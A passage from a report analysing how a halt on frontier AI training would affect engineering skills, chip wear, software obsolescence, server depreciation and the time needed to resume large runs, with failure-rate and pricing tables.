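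The evidence on training runs supports a position between the two. The OpenAI estimate suggests that a lab could repeat its last run without much trouble if its systems still worked. But the 64-fold jump would skip the intermediate runs in which engineers normally discover what breaks. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs revealed delays that its emulation had missed, and Yandex's engineers could study an instability cheaply only after a larger run had revealed it. A lab attempting the jump would face several years' worth of such problems at once, with engineers who were out of practice.

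The delay from lost skills would also depend on how the pause ended. If the authorities raised the limit in steps, labs could relearn the skills on runs of moderate size, as they do now. If a government suddenly withdrew from the pause and ordered the largest possible run, its engineers couldn't practice on smaller runs first, and lost skills would delay them most. AI Impacts also notes that whether developers catch up after a pause matters to a leading company considering pausing alone, because the company would use up its lead if it didn't catch up.

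### AI agents that do the engineering

AI agents now do much of this engineering, and they could either preserve the skill or hasten its loss. An agent that could diagnose a stalled job before a halt could still do so years later on the same system, provided the model had been stored. It could also pass on experience that new engineers would otherwise lose when the old ones left. But its knowledge would not cover systems newer than the last ones it had learned about, and a strict halt might also restrict the use of the best agents. People would also get less practice, because agents would be doing the routine work on the smaller runs that the rules allowed. Amazon's engineers caught the errors in their tuning agent's recorded lessons because they had the original measurements and knew how to read them. After a long halt, a team might have agents that offered a confident diagnosis of a failing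 frontier run, but nobody with enough recent experience to judge whether it was right.

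## How quickly training software and clusters go out of date

A team that resumed frontier training after a long halt would need a working cluster and software that runs on it, and both would have changed in the meantime. Chip makers release faster chips, old chips wear out, software companies drop support for old versions, and owners put their clusters to other uses. These changes happen at very different speeds.

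### New generations of chips

NVIDIA brings out a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, usually with an improved version of the old one in between. NVIDIA reported with its results that the latest generation, Vera Rubin, shipped in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is nearly a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue.

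The table gives peak speeds in units of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A dash means the chip has no floating-point format of that size.

| Chip | First shipped | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | GPUs joined by the fastest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | 40 or 80 GB | 8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – | 80 GB | 8 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 GB | 72 |
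| Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 72 |

Speed at 16 bits rose about 13-fold in six years, or 1.5-fold a year. If each chip uses the smallest number format it supports, the rise is 112-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The gap was widest in the latest step, from Blackwell to Rubin. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits but 3.5 times as fast at 8 and 4 bits, so a lab that kept training at 16 bits would miss most of the improvement.

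NVIDIA projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month would take a quarter as many GPUs with Rubin as with GB200. This is a vendor's forecast for a model that few companies could afford to train, and it presumably assumes low-precision training.

The biggest change for the layout of a run came with Blackwell, which extended the fastest links from 8 GPUs to a rack of 72. Rubin kept the rack of 72 and raised link speed from 1.8 to 3 terabytes a second per GPU, but computation sped up even more. With 8-bit numbers, a Rubin chip does about twice as many operations as a Blackwell chip for each byte its links can carry, which makes communication harder to hide behind computation. Rubin's published specifications also changed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* listed links of 3.6 terabytes a second and memory that delivers 22, while NVIDIA's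 product page now gives 3 and 19.2. Engineers can plan a layout in advance, but they need the chips to finish tuning it.

Google's chips follow a similar pattern. Its Ironwood chip trains about five times as fast as the TPU v5p in the same 16-bit format, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. In April 2026 Google announced a successor, TPU 8t, in groups of 9,600 chips with "nearly 3x" the computing performance of an Ironwood group (Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*). However, xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* says Google gave the training speedup only for 4-bit numbers. Ironwood has no 4-bit format, and its published speed of 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second per group is for 8-bit numbers. If TPU 8t runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, the improvement in the same format is only about 1.4-fold. Some calculations also don't suit 4-bit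 numbers, according to ServeTheHome.

The pace may be increasing. Google took more than a decade to produce eight generations of TPUs, but it announced four new systems in 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Announced systems aren't always ready to use, though. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed TPU 8t as "coming soon" after Google had added the two newest systems to it.

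New hardware can also make an old skill less necessary. Google designed TPU 8t to route around broken links without stopping a job and to reconfigure the network around failed hardware without human help. Its target is more than 97% useful time, while Gemini 2.5, trained on older chips, spent 93.4% of its run computing. If Google meets that target, engineers on the new system would have less recovery work to do.

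### A number format that brought its own failures

Number formats with fewer bits also introduce new ways for training to fail. NVIDIA built microscaling formats into Blackwell. In these formats, 32 neighbouring values share one scale, a power of two, so each value needs only a few bits of its own. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) trained nearly 1,000 small language models with different combinations of these formats. Every combination eventually became unstable, especially when larger models trained for longer.

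One cause was a quirk in how the scale works. A common 8-bit version can represent numbers up to 448. The software takes the largest value in the block, rounds it down to a power of two and divides by 256 to get the scale:

scale = 2^(⌊log₂ max⌋ − 8)

Suppose a block of 32 values contains only numbers between 0.90 and 0.99. The largest rounds down to 1/2, so the scale is 1/512. Dividing by the scale turns 0.90 into about 461 and 0.99 into about 507. Both are above the maximum of 448, so the chip stores all 32 values as 448, which represents 0.875 once scaled back.

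Most blocks avoid this because they contain a wide range of values. But the learned weights in a model's normalisation layers tend to cluster close to 1, so whole blocks can collapse at once. The resulting gradient errors all point in the same direction and accumulate from step to step. In nearly all the language models, the gradient grew out of control before the loss spiked.

Anand and Su also tested how late an engineer could intervene. They used a simplified network that trained normally in 32-bit arithmetic but always failed around step 5,100 in the 8-bit format. Switching to 32 bits at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, apparently because too much damage had already accumulated. The obvious repair, raising the shared scale by one power of two, made little difference, so the clamping may not be the whole cause.

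Using the small format only in the forward pass kept the language models stable, and so did keeping activations in bfloat16. With bfloat16 activations, the models did about as well as those trained entirely in bfloat16. Both precautions give up some of the speed that the small format was meant to provide.

Practising on this failure takes little compute. The largest models in the study took 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 35 hours on one of the hypothetical frontier run's chips. But an engineer who had stopped working before these formats arrived would not know to look for it, and the standard protections against growing logits don't address it.

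### How fast chips wear out

The best-known public figures come from Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. Of its 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. With 16,384 GPUs, the annual rate per GPU is

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

If chips failed at that rate and nobody replaced them, the share still working after t years would be e^(−0.091t). A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 76,000 working after three years and 64,000 after five.

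The real losses are almost certainly smaller, because an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip is permanently lost. When GPU memory has an error that its error-correcting code can't repair, the driver can retire the affected area, and the chip keeps working with slightly less memory. Kim and colleagues describe an AMD chip on which one such fault removes 16 pages of memory and leaves the rest usable. Other chips return to service after a reset or repair. In the 256-GPU study mentioned earlier, a restart could fix 73% of failures of all kinds.

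Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs also had fewer GPU failures. Salpekar and colleagues count 155 interruptions from high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation among 678 in total. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and eight GPUs per server, that is 3.2% of GPUs a year, about a third of the earlier rate. The table shows what would remain if every one of these failures killed a chip, and if only 27% did:

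| Failure record | Share of failures that are permanent | Loss per year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All | 9.1% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 27% | 2.5% | 93% | 88% |
| Later Meta job | All | 3.2% | 91% | 85% |
| Later Meta job | 27% | 0.9% | 97% | 96% |

The 27% is only an illustration, since GPU faults may be harder to clear than other failures. At ByteDance, a restart resolved just 22.7%.

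These figures also assume that a chip is equally likely to fail at any age. Electronic equipment often fails more when it is new or old than in between. Neither of Meta's records follows the same chips for years, so they can't show when the later rise begins. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites an unnamed Google architect's 2024 estimate that a data-centre GPU has a service life of one to three years. For half of all chips to fail within three years, the annual rate would have to be 23%, two and a half times the worst rate in the table. The same article reports a claim by NVIDIA's finance chief that A100s sold six years ago are still fully in use, which would mean the surviving chips are busy but doesn't show how many have failed.

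Newer chips don't necessarily last longer. A study that Kim and colleagues cite found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s with 96 GB as on A100s with 40 GB. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which could account for most of the difference, but the rate per gigabyte was still a third higher.

The location of the failed GPUs may matter more than their number. If every failure were permanent, 85% of GPUs would survive five years at the later job's failure rate, but only 28% of eight-GPU servers would still have all eight working. At the Llama 3 rate, under 3% of servers would. Technicians would have to move working GPUs between servers to get full sets of eight. They would also need other parts, because storage drives, switches, cables and devices on the servers' internal connections interrupted training in the later job nearly as often as the GPUs did.

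### How long software stays current

A team can store its training code with every library it depends on and run the same copy years later, as long as the chips and the rest of the machine stay the same. Problems arise when only some of these parts change.

The driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU, usually has the shortest official support period. NVIDIA supports an ordinary production branch of its data-centre driver for one year and a long-term branch for three. After that it issues no more security fixes, which matters greatly for a cluster that holds a valuable model. New drivers can run programs built for older versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, so a team can update the driver without rebuilding everything else.

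Nvidia has released a new major version of CUDA about every two and a half years, in 2020, 2022 and 2025. The 2025 version, CUDA 13, dropped support for three generations of chips, including the 2017 V100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. New versions of CUDA supported the V100 for about eight years, longer than any cloud company expects to keep a server. Engineers can still use a V100 with CUDA 12, but not with libraries that require CUDA 13.

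PyTorch changes much faster. Between January 2024 and October 2025 it had a new release about every three months. Its developers aim to keep stable features compatible but may break them with one release's notice. Google promises three months' notice for JAX, its equivalent. A team that halted for two years could miss eight PyTorch releases and their warnings.

Most of these changes are easy to adapt to once an engineer has identified them. In January 2025, for example, PyTorch's default settings began to block checkpoints that contain arbitrary Python objects, because a malicious file could run code. Some old checkpoints stopped loading until the user changed one setting. A team returning after years away would face many such changes at once, in libraries that depend on one another.

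The small programs that do the heavy arithmetic take the most work to rewrite, because their speed depends on the details of one chip. The second version of FlashAttention, for example, used only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. In 2024, two years after the chip appeared, a third version reached up to 75% by using matrix instructions that exist only on that generation. It therefore can't run on Blackwell, and the developers had to write another version. The fastest code needs a major revision about every two years, while the code that describes the model may last much longer.

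Google's new chips run several existing frameworks, including JAX and PyTorch, so a team would not have to start again. But Converge Digest reports that direct PyTorch support was still in preview when Google announced the chips, and that Google offers separate tools for writing custom low-level programs. A team that had tuned its own low-level programs for GPUs would need to rewrite them.

### The dispute over how long a server lasts

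Companies also have to estimate how long their chips will stay useful, because they spread the cost over that period in their accounts. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Spreading its price over eight years instead of four cuts the yearly expense from $10,000 to $5,000, so profits rise in those first four years even though the business is no different.

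In January 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers from five years to five and a half. Amazon cited the pace of AI development, and its change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta expected its change to save $2.9 billion in depreciation in 2025. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that Meta had already raised its estimate from four years to five, and that the latest change added $1.00 to its annual earnings per share.

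In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026) disagrees in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Under accounting rules, useful life is the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different plans can honestly give different figures for the same server. A company that expects to sell its servers after three years would also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the difference in annual cost.

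Cooper adds that a wrong estimate eventually becomes visible. For example, Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early. This is also the best evidence here for Burry's side, since some equipment did not last as long as Amazon had assumed.

Rents for old chips have so far favoured the longer estimates. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the company had immediately rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the hourly rent for an H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September 2026, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. At the end of November, the estimated rents per GPU-hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied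 GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) were:

| Chip | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $10.85 |

These prices are approximate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The prices also reflect a severe shortage, so rents for old chips could fall quickly if new ones became plentiful or a halt on training reduced demand.

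### Why a working chip can be obsolete

A chip's economic life ends when its owner can do better without it, which can be long before it breaks. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity costs 13 cents an hour. The chip rents for $2.95 an hour, so owners have no reason to switch it off.

The owner may still have a reason to replace an old chip that works. Many data centres are short of power, and a B200 and its share of the server draw about 1.8 kilowatts. At November's rental prices, a kilowatt earns $5.30 an hour when used for B200s and $2.30 when used for H100s. If the extra income covers the price of the new chip, replacing the old one makes financial sense. But new chips often need different cooling and power equipment, as Rajgopal notes, so old chips can stay profitable for longer in an old building.

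At the failure rates above, most chips would last longer than the five or six years that accountants estimate. Those estimates therefore reflect when a company expects to want the space and power for better chips more than when the old ones will break. That timing depends on how fast chips improve.

### Turning serving clusters back to training

During a halt, owners would probably use their training clusters to serve finished models to customers, as they already do with older chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, argues that demand for freely downloadable models extends the useful life of older GPUs. Chips that serve models also stay powered, cooled and maintained.

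How easily a cluster could return to training depends on its network. A model in service usually fits on a few servers or a single rack, so the owner can let the network between racks deteriorate, or move racks to different sites, without customers noticing. Google's serving chip, TPU 8i, has a different network from its training chip, TPU 8t. According to Converge Digest, TPU 8i comes in groups of up to 1,152 chips, and in a system of 1,024 a message needs at most 7 hops instead of 16. A training group of TPU 8t has 9,600 chips, so owners would have to join more than eight serving groups to match it. Vahdat says both chips can run either kind of work, but owners would lose some efficiency.

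The owner would also have to retest every chip. The speed of generating text depends mainly on memory speed, so much of a chip's arithmetic hardware sits idle, and some defects show up only under heavy use. A chip with such a defect could serve customers for years and then start corrupting gradients in its first week of training. One broken chip in a serving cluster affects only the customers on that server, so the owner has less reason to look for marginal chips than a team whose whole training run depends on every chip working.

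Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because most of the chips in such a run may be generating text. Google Cloud recommends TPU 8i for both serving and reinforcement learning. The owner of a serving cluster could leave most of it unchanged and add a smaller group of chips to compute the updates.

The largest obstacle may be the rental income the owner gives up. The hypothetical frontier run needs 125 million chip-hours, which would cost $369 million on H100s at November's rent, almost 50% more than the $250 million assumed earlier. A company could decide to pay that. A government in a hurry could take the chips, in which case the weeks of testing and network repairs would matter more than the money.

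### If new chips stopped too

If an agreement halted both large training runs and chip production, clusters would decline mainly through wear. Suppose a 100,000-chip cluster lay in storage or kept serving models for five years, with every chip failure permanent and no replacements. At the later Meta failure rate, 85,000 chips would still work, and the 52-day run would take 61 days. At the Llama 3 rate, 64,000 would still work, and the run would take 82 days.

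These losses are small compared with the breakout time of two to three years in the September proposal. Wear alone would not make a stored cluster harmless within any period negotiators are likely to consider. Owners would also have good reason to keep old chips running because they could not buy better ones, so the chips' economic life would get closer to their physical life.

Old knowledge would also stay more useful. With no new chips to support, software developers would have less reason to change the programs that do the heavy arithmetic, and a stored copy of the training software would still work on the machines. The returning engineers could use their old settings but would need to adjust the layout for a smaller cluster with gaps. A shortage of parts could become a bigger problem than the loss of chips if the factories that made switches, cables and power supplies for these clusters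 had moved to other products.

### If chips kept improving

A halt that covered only training would have nearly the opposite effect. Companies would keep buying new chips to serve models and retiring old chips. After four years, there might be two new generations of chips that nobody had used for a very large training run. Any problems with them would show up in the first run after the halt, as problems with Blackwell's number formats showed up in small models.

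Faster chips would more than make up for the lost tuning. If 16-bit speed kept rising 1.5-fold a year, chips would be 5.5 times as fast after four years. Even if a badly tuned program used only half as much of a chip's speed as a well-tuned one, as FlashAttention did on the H100, each chip would still do 2.7 times as much work as before. Speed per dollar would rise more slowly, because each new chip costs more.

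The 52-day run on 100,000 chips would also need only about 18,000 of the faster chips, or 37,000 with the bad tuning. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the original cluster would lose a chip every 30 minutes, compared with about every 80 minutes for 37,000 chips and every 2.7 hours for 18,000. Because fewer chips would have to work together, a team could repeat the last run before the halt without the hardest skills in recovering from failures, and would need those skills again only for a much larger run.

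The effect on a limit set in chips would be just as large. To keep the total 16-bit speed of the largest permitted cluster constant over those four years, regulators would have to lower a 10,000-chip limit to about 1,800.
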